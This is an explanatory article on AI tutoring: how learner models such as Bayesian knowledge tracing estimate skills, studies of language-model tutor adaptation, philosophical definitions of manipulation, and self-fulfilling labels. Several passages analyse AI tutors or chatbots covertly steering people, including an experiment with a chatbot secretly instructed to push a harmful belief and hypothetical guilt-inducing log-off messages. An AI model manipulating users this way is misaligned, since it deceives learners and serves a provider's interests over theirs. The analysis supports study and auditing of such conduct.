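# AI tutors and learner models: telling tailored teaching from manipulation and self-fulfilling labels

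## What a learner model is and how a tutor acts on it

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one learner at a time by setting problems, giving hints, correcting mistakes and answering questions. Researchers have built them for decades. The older kind, called an intelligent tutoring system, follows rules that specialists wrote by hand for a single subject. Many newer tutors run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both kinds can adapt their teaching to each learner, but they need some information about the learner to do so.

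*Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "learner model" to mean a structured record of a student's knowledge, skills, misconceptions, progress or emotional state. With language models, the term also needs to cover what a system assumes about a learner without writing it down, since an unwritten assumption can change the teaching as much as a stored one. Adaptation is any change in the teaching that depends on the learner model.

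A learner is solving 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 in Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system for linear equations (example adapted from *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* by Borchers and Shou (2025)). The learner correctly reaches 2x + 4 = 6 and next has to divide both sides by 2, but forgets to divide the 4 and writes x + 4 = 3. The tutor marks the line wrong and explains what is missing. Suppose it also lowers its estimate of the learner's ability to divide a whole sum by a number, and sets 5x + 10 = 20, which requires the same step, instead of the harder equation due next.

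The line x + 4 = 3 is the evidence, "This learner probably cannot yet divide a sum by a number" is the estimate, and setting 5x + 10 = 20 is the teaching decision. Keeping these separate is useful because any one of them can be wrong while the others are fine. The learner may know the rule and have been careless, so that the evidence is real but the estimate is false. Or the estimate may be right and the extra equation a poor response to it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *RegulaTutor* that repeated errors on a concept are not enough to decide whether a tutor should reteach it, break the procedure into smaller steps or ask learners to check their own reasoning. Such errors also do not show, by themselves, that a learner lacks motivation.

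### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The most common way to get from evidence to estimate in intelligent tutoring systems is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It makes a drastic simplification: for each skill, a learner either knows it or does not. The system can't observe which, so it keeps a probability and updates it after every answer. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, set out the four parameters that the standard version needs for each skill:

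- prior knowledge, the probability that the learner knew the skill before any practice;
- learning (T), the probability that a learner who does not know the skill picks it up at a given practice opportunity;
- guess (G), the probability of a right answer without the skill;
- slip (S), the probability of a wrong answer despite having it.

Call the current estimate P. A right answer can come about because the learner knows the skill and does not slip, which has probability P(1 − S), or because the learner lacks it and guesses well, which has probability (1 − P)G. Bayes' rule takes the share of the first in the total:

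$$q = \frac{P(1-S)}{P(1-S) + (1-P)G}$$

After a wrong answer the same reasoning gives

$$q = \frac{PS}{PS + (1-P)(1-G)}$$

In both cases the method then allows for the chance that the learner has just learned something from the attempt:

$$P_{\text{new}} = q + (1-q)T$$

Doroudi and Brunskill fitted a model with prior knowledge 0.071, learning 0.096, guess 0.209 and slip 0.203. In this model, the probability that a learner knows the skill and answers the first question correctly is 0.071 × 0.797 ≈ 0.057. The probability that a learner doesn't know the skill but guesses correctly is 0.929 × 0.209 ≈ 0.194. After a correct answer, the probability q that the learner already knew the skill is therefore 0.057 / 0.251, or about 0.226. Adding the chance of learning raises the estimate to 0.226 + 0.774 × 0.096 ≈ 0.300, so one right answer has taken it from 7% to 30%. It stays well below half because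 the learner probably started without the skill, which makes a lucky guess the more likely explanation.

After a wrong first answer, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 0.019, but the learning step then raises it to 0.113, above its starting value. The estimate rises because BKT assumes that practice may teach the learner whether or not the answer was right. If the learner keeps answering incorrectly, the estimate settles near 0.13 rather than falling towards zero.

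A BKT system usually decides whether to give more practice on a skill or move on. It moves on when the estimate passes a mastery threshold, typically 0.95. With the parameters above, a run of right answers gives estimates of 0.300, 0.657, 0.891 and 0.972, so a learner who makes no mistakes gets four problems. A wrong answer on the third problem would lower the estimate from 0.657 to 0.394 and lengthen the practice considerably. The mathematics doesn't determine the threshold, so whoever sets it has to make a trade-off. A higher threshold gives more learners practice they don't need, while a lower one moves more learners on without the skill. Some systems don't use probabilities. ASSISTments, an online learning platform, has used a rule that ends practice after three right answers in a row.

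There is as much reason to doubt the parameters as the threshold. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted theirs to data from 200 simulated learners, each equally likely to be slow, with a learning probability of 0.05, or fast, with 0.3. The fitted value was 0.096, nearly double the slow learners' true rate, so a tutor using it could move them on before they have mastered the skill.

BKT also needs right or wrong answers to questions that each test one skill, and much learning doesn't produce them. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a Python course they ran, in which students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a syntax error. If BKT had been given those first attempts, it would have recorded repeated failures and never classed a skill as mastered.

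Deep knowledge tracing relaxes the all-or-nothing assumption. It trains a neural network on the answer histories of many learners, then uses a new learner's answers, in order, to predict how likely they are to get the next question right. The network can pick up patterns across skills that nobody specified in advance. But no number inside it represents "guess" or "slip", so a builder can't easily explain why an estimate changed. This is a problem for anyone who wants an open learner model, one that learners can inspect.

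Hooshyar and colleagues' results suggest that a general-purpose language model is a poor substitute for either method. They compared how well deep knowledge tracing and a widely used language model predicted learners' next answers from the same large dataset. Deep knowledge tracing reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's AUC was 6% lower, even after nearly 198 hours of extra training on the task. It made larger errors early in a learner's sequence, when a tutor has the least information, and its mastery estimates were unstable, sometimes moving in the wrong direction after an answer. A stronger language model might close the gap in prediction. The instability is more worrying for a tutor, because teaching based on an unstable estimate will be erratic too.

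### Where a language-model tutor gets its picture

A language model works from its general training and the text it is given, without a built-in table of skills and probabilities. A learner's details can get into that text by several routes.

A language model's simplest source of information about a learner is the prompt, the instructions and background that the builder supplies. A prompt may state that the learner is fourteen, dislikes exams and has just made a certain mistake. The conversation is another source. If a learner writes "I have no idea where to start", the language model's next reply may be simpler and more encouraging. The judgement behind that change exists only inside the language model, so an auditor can't look it up.

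Saved memory lets a tutor keep its learner model from one session to the next. *DeepTutor* (2026) describes a tutor that uses a store of personal memory both to help with problems and to choose practice questions. RegulaTutor, built by Li and colleagues, keeps each tentative claim about a learner with the records that support it, the remaining uncertainty and a list of conclusions that the records do not justify. These details, which most notes about a student lack, give a reviewer something to check.

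Finally, a tutor can use a separate model to estimate what the learner knows and add the result to the language model's prompt. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with Khanmigo, the tutor made by the online education non-profit Khan Academy. The platform already sorts learners into levels on each skill. A learner who gets less than 70% right in an exercise has "attempted" the skill, one who gets 70% or more is "familiar" with it, and one who gets everything right is "proficient". A proficient learner who then answers correctly on a unit test has "mastered" the skill. This rule is cruder than BKT but easy to understand. The experiment put the learner's level and an explanation of the scale into Khanmigo's prompt.

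In the more elaborate system of Chung and colleagues, a language model reads each student's chat messages and code edits, estimates how many serious attempts a problem took and rates the quality of the conversation. A separate algorithm uses these results to estimate the student's starting performance, learning speed and ceiling, meaning the best performance the student would reach after solving every problem. It then simulates possible sequences of problems and picks the next one from four levels of difficulty. A survey and the student's earlier modules supply a first guess at the estimate before the first problem of a module appears.

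### Whether the estimate reaches the teaching

A tutor can have a learner model without using it to decide how to teach. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutoring and found that only 20 had an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge, misconceptions, goals, profile or feelings. Of those 20, 14 used the estimate to select or change a later teaching action. Explicit teaching policies, such as asking guiding questions before giving answers, were more common, appearing in 62 of the 88 studies. Only nine studies linked an estimate, an action that depended on it, an explicit teaching policy and a measured result for the learner or the task.

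In these counts, Adak and colleagues marked unclear cases as absent, and their 88 studies are not a random sample of the field. They also counted a tutor as having no learner state if it adapts through the conversation alone, without an explicit estimate. The remaining 68 studies may well contain adaptation, but they lack an estimate that somebody could compare with the learner's real knowledge.

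Borchers and Shou tested whether language models use information about a learner by removing pieces of it from the prompt. They used 75 scenarios from sessions in which ten children worked on Lynnette's equations with a parent's help. The full prompt for each scenario contained the child's correct steps, the child's mistakes, the tutoring system's suggested next step, the skills involved and any hints on display. They made five more versions of each prompt, each missing a different piece, and gave all six to Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o. The models produced 1,350 suggestions for what the parent might say next. Borchers and Shou converted these into numerical vectors that represent meaning and measured whether removing a piece shifted the vectors.

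Borchers and Shou found no significant shift in fourteen of the fifteen combinations of model and missing piece. The exception was Llama3-70B, whose responses changed when the child's mistakes were missing (p = 0.035). They concluded that the models adapt very little and, in their current form, are unlikely to match the learning benefits of established tutoring systems.

The result is weaker than it looks, though. Their test compares the average distance between responses to the same scenario with and without a piece of information to the average distance after shuffling all the responses together. As they describe the procedure, shuffling mostly pairs responses to different scenarios. The test could therefore detect adaptation only if deleting a child's mistakes changed the response more than switching to a different scenario did. Eleven of the fifteen p-values are above 0.9, as one would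 expect if the paired responses were closer together than random pairs. The one positive result is shaky too, because fifteen independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false positive about half the time. The experiment rules out a drastic reaction to missing information but not a modest one, which may be all that good tutoring requires.

It also tested models from 2024. In *Learning Context Matters*, Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026) used a similar removal method on GPT-5.2, with a different task. They wrote profiles of 50 artificial calculus students from the statistics of a standard questionnaire on motivation and study habits. The model picked the five most important of 22 teaching strategies for each student, first with only the learning goal and then with the full profile. For all 50 students, the full profile moved the model's plan closer to the plans of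 two experienced calculus instructors, although a large gap remained.

Then they removed traits one by one from a single profile, which had 15 traits from the questionnaire and 8 irrelevant ones, such as having two siblings. If the model were using the profile sensibly, removing the traits that the instructors rated as important should have changed the plan most. But the correlation between a trait's importance and its influence on the plan was about 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A taste for crossword puzzles had a noticeable effect, while the student's habits of critical thinking had almost none. Some of this may be noise, since each plan is an average over repeated runs, and the importance ratings are uncertain because the two instructors agreed on average on about two strategies out of five. Still, the older models seemed to ignore the learner, whereas GPT-5.2 responded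 to the profile, but about as readily to unimportant traits as to important ones.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the other side, from a teaching puzzle that psychologists had used on people. A learner travels through a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher, here a language model, watches one journey and may reveal a single connection. A good teacher works out from the journey which connection the learner must be missing, instead of just pointing to the largest reward. For most models, this strategy best explained their choices, and most scored close to the ideal teacher. So in a well-defined problem where they have all the facts, models can choose as though they had inferred what a learner lacks. But prompting them to mark the likely gaps first, which had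 helped human teachers, did not reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse.

Real tutoring is messier, and there the performance drops. LongTutor, a test with 1,000 cases, gives a model 199 records of a learner's past work and scores it separately on finding the relevant facts, diagnosing the learner's difficulty and teaching. The split follows evidence, estimate and decision almost exactly. Li and colleagues ran it on five models from 2026:

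| Model on its own | Evidence (% correct) | Diagnosis (% correct) | Teaching (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 41.5 | 48.2 | 3.11 |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 57.4 | 45.5 | 3.41 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.9 | 37.7 | 3.56 |
| Kimi-k3 | 47.2 | 25.8 | 3.05 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 56.4 | 29.3 | 3.03 |

None of the five models diagnosed even half of the cases correctly, and doing well on one measure didn't mean doing well on the others. DeepSeek-v4-pro was the worst at finding the facts but the best at diagnosis, and GPT-5.6-sol got the highest mark for teaching with a middling diagnosis score. When Li and colleagues ran Gemini-3.7-flash inside RegulaTutor, its evidence score rose to 75.6% and its teaching score to 3.92, but its score for diagnosing learners fell to 37.6%. A language model gave the teaching scores, so they measure how a lesson reads, not what anyone would learn from it. A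 buyer who judges a tutor by sample dialogues has much the same limited information.

A tutor that asks about a student's approach may still not support it. *MUSE* (2026) measured how often tutors supported the student's proposed approach to programming problems with several valid solutions. For three models, opening with a question about the student's approach raised the rate by 12 to 20 percentage points when the student's idea was sound. It helped less reliably when the student's reasoning was wrong, which is when students most need a tutor to follow their thinking.

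### What adaptation is worth

Adapting lessons to each learner can go wrong in many ways. Giving everyone the same lesson needs no learner model and so cannot misjudge anybody, but it wastes the time of those who already know the material and loses those who are not ready for it.

Chung and colleagues have one of the better recent estimates of what adaptation adds, because they varied only the sequence of problems. They randomly assigned students at ten Taipei high schools to the adaptive sequence or a fixed one that ran from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and chatbot for five months, then took a written exam without any devices. Among the 770 students analyzed, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 0.02 to 0.28, so the gain is probably real but could be quite small. Nearly all of it came from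 beginners, who gained 0.215 standard deviations, compared with 0.008 for students who already knew some Python. The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts on them. Chung and colleagues attribute most of the gain to that extra effort.

Adapting the wording of explanations seems to have less effect. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model explained each student's own errors. These explanations brought no detectable improvement over generic ones, and neither kind reliably beat just showing the correct answer. A tutor did help when it stepped in after every error and questioned students until they reached the right answer, but those students also practised for nearly twice as long, and some of the benefit may come from the extra practice.

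## Telling tailored teaching from manipulation and from self-fulfilling labels

In the Taipei trial, the adaptive sequence seems to have improved beginners' learning mainly by getting them to spend longer on the problems and make more attempts. A company that cared only about its usage figures would also want students to spend longer. An auditor who looks only at students' behaviour may therefore be unable to tell a good tutor from a bad one.

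Steering is any adaptation meant to change what a learner chooses, wants or does, whether or not it is acceptable. Tailoring is adaptation that serves the learner's own learning goals by means the learner could be told about. Much steering is also tailoring, such as persuading a learner to check each line of working. Manipulation is steering that bypasses the learner's judgement, for instance by applying hidden pressure or exploiting a known weakness.

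Philosophers disagree about what counts as bypassing someone's judgement, and ordinary good teaching seems to fit many of their definitions.

### What counts as manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that they mean influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. It typically exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The definition explains well what is wrong with manipulation, since people can't weigh up or resist an influence they don't notice. But it leaves out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative even though they are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That doesn't help much with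 a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager's intention is obvious.

Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. If it has to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything qualifies. Even a guilt trip would not, because it gives its target plenty to think about. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include far too much, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing smartly for an interview.

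Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his account, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Philosophers who like this approach disagree about whether the standards are the manipulator's own or the objectively correct ones. A teacher who honestly passes on a mistake could count as manipulative only if the standards are the objectively correct ones.

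Noggle's early account handles trickery better than pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The patient needn't believe anything false, yet the doctor has neither convinced nor forced him. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both trickery and pressure. He holds that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often do without that explanation. One can identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. This approach suits an auditor, who has to make a judgment before philosophers agree on a definition.

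Most of these definitions also assume a manipulator with intentions, which a tutoring program may not have. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore describe manipulation by AI along four dimensions:

- incentive: influencing people in some way increases the reward that the system gets in training;
- intent: the system behaves as though it were planning how the influence will serve an objective, which implies nothing about an inner life;
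- covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them;
- harm: on balance, the person would have been better off if the system had not acted.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition, because each dimension has problems. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but if a definition leaves it out, a random action tried once during training could count as manipulation. It is unclear how much people have to know about a system before its influence counts as open. Researchers can't determine by measurement alone which changes in a person are harmful.

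### Why teaching is a hard case

Good teachers withhold answers, change what their pupils want and act on judgements that the pupils never hear. Suppose a teacher decides that a pupil isn't ready for equations with fractions and picks a different question without saying why. This fits the definition of hidden influence, because the pupil doesn't notice it and couldn't easily find out about it. It also targets a weakness, the gap in the pupil's algebra. But the teacher is trying to close that gap, whereas a manipulator needs the weakness to last at least until the manipulation has worked.

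Withholding and simplifying are awkward for Noggle's account. A teacher who answers a wrong solution with a question leaves a false belief in place for a while. Teachers also tell young children that they can't take 7 from 3, knowing this is untrue. One can reply that the simplification brings the children closer to the truth and that a later lesson will correct it. But then we have to apply the standard to a whole course of teaching rather than to a single remark.

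Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, which would spare them from deciding which influences are harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless if it did not act on it. Students can also consent to the influence by asking for it.

A test based on harm is no easier to apply. Learners change as they grow up, with or without a tutor, so comparing them with their earlier selves would attribute every change to the tutor. If a tutor gets a girl so interested in algebra that she gives up drawing, whether this harmed her depends on what one values.

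A tutor can't avoid influencing learners, since every exercise has to start with something and all feedback has some tone, but this doesn't by itself justify influencing them deliberately. People use a similar argument to defend nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for his interview.

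### Deciding for children

Adults make decisions for children that they wouldn't make for other adults, and the case for this paternalism is strong in education. Nobody can judge the worth of algebra before learning some, and a ten-year-old who gives it up can't foresee what that will rule out. Schools therefore have to start teaching before children can give informed consent.

It is less clear that paternalism can excuse manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers and improves her critical thinking. On one common view, the manipulation is still a wrong, though the benefits may outweigh it, and getting the same result openly would have been better. Massimo Renzo also objects to benevolent manipulation, arguing that the manipulator has made the other person's success his own goal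 and is imposing it on her.

Schools can usually require a class openly, so they have less excuse for tricking children into it than one might expect. Many non-rational methods are still acceptable, and there is nothing underhand about teaching young children to count with songs and stickers. But children are easier to trick and frighten than adults, and a method that relies on their gullibility or fears exploits the same immaturity that was supposed to justify deciding for them.

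The justification weakens as a child gets older, and it never covers what is good only for the company that sells the tutor. The company has no parental authority of its own. It can at most act for parents or a school, who need to know what it is doing. Carroll and colleagues mention another possible check, asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change. This is worth doing with older learners, but their approval is weak evidence because successful manipulation may also produce it.

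### Four tests for a tutor

The following tests are a synthesis of these accounts:

1. Whose goal does the method serve?
2. By what means does it work?
3. Would it still work if the learner knew about it?
4. Can the learner refuse?

The goal test draws mainly on Renzo's view that manipulation uses people's own power to decide for somebody else's ends. It is most informative when the interests of the learner and the provider diverge, for instance when a learner has mastered the topic and could stop. Satisfaction ratings are a poor guide. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which students in active classes learned more than others but felt they had learned less. A tutor that maximised the feeling of progress could therefore easily reduce how much students learn.

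To apply the means test, an auditor can use Rudinow's definition to look for anything false or misleading and any reliance on a weakness, such as a fear of disappointing people. Noggle's standards help with borderline cases. For example, a warning that frightens a learner is fair if the danger warrants that much fear.

The disclosure test comes from Alan Strudler, who describes manipulation as changing people's behaviour by a process that works only because they don't know about it. An experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, suggests how much difference disclosure can make. In it, 488 American adults asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics, such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, about half the participants began to see on-screen disclosures that named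 the manipulative tactics, highlighted the wording that used them and revealed the chatbot's hidden aims. Participants without these disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the belief on a 100-point scale, and those with them moved 3.3.

But the disclosures also warned people that the chatbot could be manipulative, which might put them off honest advice too. Smith and colleagues did not test the disclosures on an honest chatbot, so the experiment shows that exposing manipulation can counter it, but not that people would still follow good advice after the same warning.

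The disclosure test should require a tutor to disclose its method, but not necessarily each use of it. A question designed to catch a common error stops working if the tutor announces the trap, but it still works on a learner who knows that some questions contain traps. The test also misses a good deal, since nagging works openly and people may keep reacting to a loss or a flattering comparison even after someone has explained the trick. A tutor that passes the disclosure test must therefore still pass the means test.

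The refusal test follows Carroll and colleagues' paper, which distinguishes persuasion from coercion by whether people who know about an influence meaningfully agree to it. Refusing should also carry no artificial penalty, as it would if a doctor were going to be upset when a patient refused. Learners in compulsory schooling often can't refuse. A teacher or school then has to answer for the decision, but the lack of choice doesn't make the teaching manipulative.

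A method that relies on deception, secrecy or a learner's weakness is probably manipulative, even when it serves the learner. A method that fails only the goal test may be no worse than open advertising, though a school can still object to advertising in a lesson.

An auditor will struggle to apply these tests to transcripts alone. Two members of Smith and colleagues' team labelled the tactics in 100 of their chatbot's replies and agreed only moderately with each other. A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them at all, so the team had to take the final labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. A buyer should likewise ask for an AI tutor's instructions and the rules that trigger its messages.

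### What makes a label self-fulfilling

A tutor can pass all four tests and still hold a learner back. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes how a false belief can change people's behaviour in a way that makes the belief come true. In one example, a student is so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying, and then does badly. In another, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many of these workers had little choice but to take work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton concluded that exclusion was the cause because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had begun to admit Black workers.

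Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes that kind of comparison part of the definition, which requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. When a teacher believes that a student has great ability and teaches her better as a result, and she then does well, the prophecy is self-fulfilling only if she would have done worse had the teacher thought less of her ability. The belief has to change the student's actual performance, not just the teacher's perception of it.

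Biggs also drops the requirement that the belief start out false, because sometimes there is no prior fact to be wrong about. He calls such beliefs arbitrary. For example, it may make little sense to ask whether a child is "a maths person" before anyone has taught her much maths. He adds the condition that at least some of the people involved misread the cause and take the result as proof of ability. This misreading helps explain why such labels last, but a tutor's label can do the same damage even when the tutor's builder understands the real cause.

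For a tutor, then, a self-fulfilling label is a judgement that comes true, or truer, because the tutor taught the learner according to it. Write Y(label) for the learner's result under the teaching that the label brings, and Y(no label) for the same learner's result over the same period without it. The effect of the label is

$$E = Y(\text{label}) - Y(\text{no label})$$

A label that predicts a poor result is self-fulfilling to the extent that E is negative, and one that predicts a good result is self-fulfilling to the extent that E is positive.

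Imagine three learners whom a tutor labels as unlikely to reach the pass mark of 60. It gives all of them an easier course, and all of them score 52:

| Learner | Score with the label | Score without it | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52 | 68 | −16 |
| Ben | 52 | 51 | +1 |
| Chloe | 52 | 40 | +12 |

The tutor correctly predicted all three failures, but that accuracy doesn't show how its labels affected the students. Ana would have passed without the label, while Ben would have failed either way. For Chloe the label was correct and useful because the easier course suited her better, though she still didn't reach the pass mark.

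In reality, nobody sees the third column, because a learner can't go through the same year twice. Estimating it requires comparing groups of learners and deciding what "without the label" means. It could mean the standard course, the next level up or a human teacher's choice, and Ana's label may look harmful compared with one of these and harmless compared with another.

### How the faults come apart

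Misclassification, where the learner model is wrong about the learner, can happen without manipulation. In the earlier example from Lynnette, the tutor might infer from a careless slip that a learner can't divide a sum by a number, tell her so and set another equation. If she solves it and moves on, she has lost two minutes, but the mistaken label hasn't become self-fulfilling.

Manipulation can rest on an accurate model. Suppose a tutor correctly infers that a boy hates to let people down, and it writes "I was hoping we'd finish this together" whenever he tries to log off. A more accurate learner model would only help the tutor time these messages better, so a builder who tries to fix every fault by improving accuracy could end up with a more effective manipulator.

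In Ana's case, nobody deceived or pressured her, and by the end of the year the label fits her, so audits for manipulation and accuracy would both miss the problem. The remedies can also conflict. Telling Ana about the label removes any secrecy, but it may discourage her, leaving her in much the same position as Merton's anxious student.

### Five cases

Holding back an answer is usually easy to defend, though it may seem high-handed. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks, "Is x = 2?" A tutor that replies with the right answer and the full derivation is correct and clear, but it leaves the student nothing to work out. A better tutor tells the student to put 2 into the equation and check. This works just as well when the student knows why the tutor is holding back the answer.

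A student who insists on being given the answer is the difficult case, because a tutor that always gives in stops teaching. Hazra and colleagues tested 11 language models with scripted students who pushed them, step by step, towards bad tutoring. The average rate of pedagogical harm was 77.8%, compared with 17.7% when the student wrote only once. A sensible compromise is to show the solution on request after the student has made a genuine attempt. Withholding it becomes objectionable if the tutor does so to prolong the session, or if the learner is an adult who needs the answer for work and has said so.

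Setting easier problems after errors raises few worries about manipulation, because the tutor can say, "You missed a step, so here are two simpler ones," without losing anything. The risk is a self-fulfilling label, because easier problems give a learner less chance to learn the harder material or to show that she could have managed it. If two right answers restore the original level, a wrong estimate does little damage. But a tutor that keeps her on easy work for a term has made a placement, a decision about her level, pace or course, perhaps without anyone noticing. The gains that beginners made in Taipei are a reason not to assume that adjusting the difficulty does harm.

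Suppose next that a tutor predicts when a learner is about to quit and praises her at that moment. Good teachers also encourage pupils who are flagging, so the timing alone is not a problem, but the praise should depend on her work. A learner takes "great work" as information about her work. If the tutor says it because she moved her cursor towards the exit, she is wrong to take it that way, even if the work is good. The method would probably also fail the disclosure test, because few people would value praise they knew was triggered by a prediction that they were about to quit. An auditor can check for this by comparing the praise given for equally good answers when the predicted risk of quitting is low and when it is high. An honest alternative is to point to something specific that the learner has just got right and offer a break.

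The accounts of manipulation disagree most about a warning such as "You're about to lose your 40-day streak!" It is true and nothing about it is hidden, so for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum it would not be manipulation. Rudinow's definition could cover it, because it plays on people's dislike of losing things. Barnhill's advice is helpful here. The feature that prompts the complaint is that the company created what the learner is now afraid to lose. Whether this is objectionable depends largely on what the streak counts. If opening the app for thirty seconds is enough to save it, the warning serves to raise the company's usage figures. A reminder passes all four tests if the learner asked for it, it is tied to practice she planned, and it is easy to switch off.

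The most serious case is a hint that a learner should drop advanced mathematics, such as "Many students find that they're happier in the standard course." This may be true, but Carroll and colleagues point out that true statements can mislead by what they imply, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. The learner hears a friendly remark about other students. She can ignore it, but she doesn't know that the tutor is steering her because of a low estimate of her ability, so she can't dispute that estimate. The tutor's goal is also doubtful if the provider advertises its pass rates, which rise when weaker students leave.

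The same hint can also become a self-fulfilling label. If she drops the course, she won't learn advanced mathematics, and she and her teachers may later take this as evidence that she lacked the ability. Hinting is wrong even if the tutor's estimate is accurate. The tutor should tell her openly that it expects her to struggle, what the estimate is based on, how uncertain it is, and what she could do to improve her chances if she stays.

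## Checking which learners the model misjudges

A tutor can tell a learner how uncertain its estimate is only if somebody has checked how often such estimates are wrong. When a tutor uses a mastery threshold, a wrong estimate can lead it to declare mastery too early, so the learner moves on without the skill, or too late, so she keeps practising something she already knows.

Too much practice wastes a learner's time, tries her patience and delays whatever comes next. But this mistake tends to correct itself, because a learner who knows the skill will get most answers right, and the tutor's estimate of her skill will eventually pass the threshold. If the tutor declares mastery too early, however, it stops setting questions on the skill and so collects no evidence that could reveal the mistake. The learner may get stuck several topics later, when the missing skill is only one of many possible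 causes.

More practice isn't always safer. Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, cite work by Prihar and colleagues in which a lower mastery threshold led to more learning overall. Students learned each topic less thoroughly but got to more of them. But Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, cite a randomized trial on the learning platform ALEKS in which a stricter rule modestly improved how much students remembered. An auditor therefore needs to measure both errors.

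### The same four answers from two learners

With the BKT parameters that Doroudi and Brunskill fitted, four right answers in a row take the estimate from 0.071 to 0.972, and a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 ends the practice. But those parameters describe a mixture of the slow and fast simulated learners, whose true learning probabilities are 0.05 and 0.3. Both kinds start without the skill, and both guess and slip with probability 0.2. Running the same formula with each group's true parameters gives different estimates for identical answers:

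| Right answers in a row | Parameters fitted to the mixture | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.215 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.547 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.837 | 0.990 |

After the fourth answer, the tutor estimates a 97% chance that the learner has the skill, but for a slow learner with the same answers, the estimate should be only 84%. About one in six slow learners who finish with these answers doesn't have the skill, compared with one in a hundred fast learners.

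Few slow learners finish this way, since only about one in 125 gets the first four problems right. To measure how often the error happens overall, Doroudi and Brunskill simulated 5,000 learners of each kind under several stopping rules. They counted the learners who finished without the skill and the extra problems the others did after learning it.

| Stopping rule | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Surplus problems, slow | Surplus problems, fast |
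|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT fitted to the mixture | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| BKT with each group's true parameters | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

An error rate of 5.5% is only slightly above the 5% allowed by the rule, but nearly all the errors fall on slow learners, and they add up over a course. If errors on different skills were independent, after 20 skills about 68% of slow learners would have moved on from at least one that they hadn't learned, compared with 6% of fast learners.

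The three-in-a-row rule does worse because of lucky guesses. A learner without the skill has only a 0.8% chance of guessing three particular answers in a row. But a slow learner needs 20 problems on average to learn the skill, and so has many more chances for a lucky run than a fast learner, who needs three or four. Five lucky guesses in a row are 25 times less likely than three, so requiring five right answers in a row nearly removes the gap, but everyone then does about ten surplus problems per skill.

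BKT is still much fairer than not adapting at all. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated giving every learner the same number of problems. Narrowing the gap between slow and fast learners to BKT's level required so much practice that learners did about 46 surplus problems on average, compared with five under BKT.

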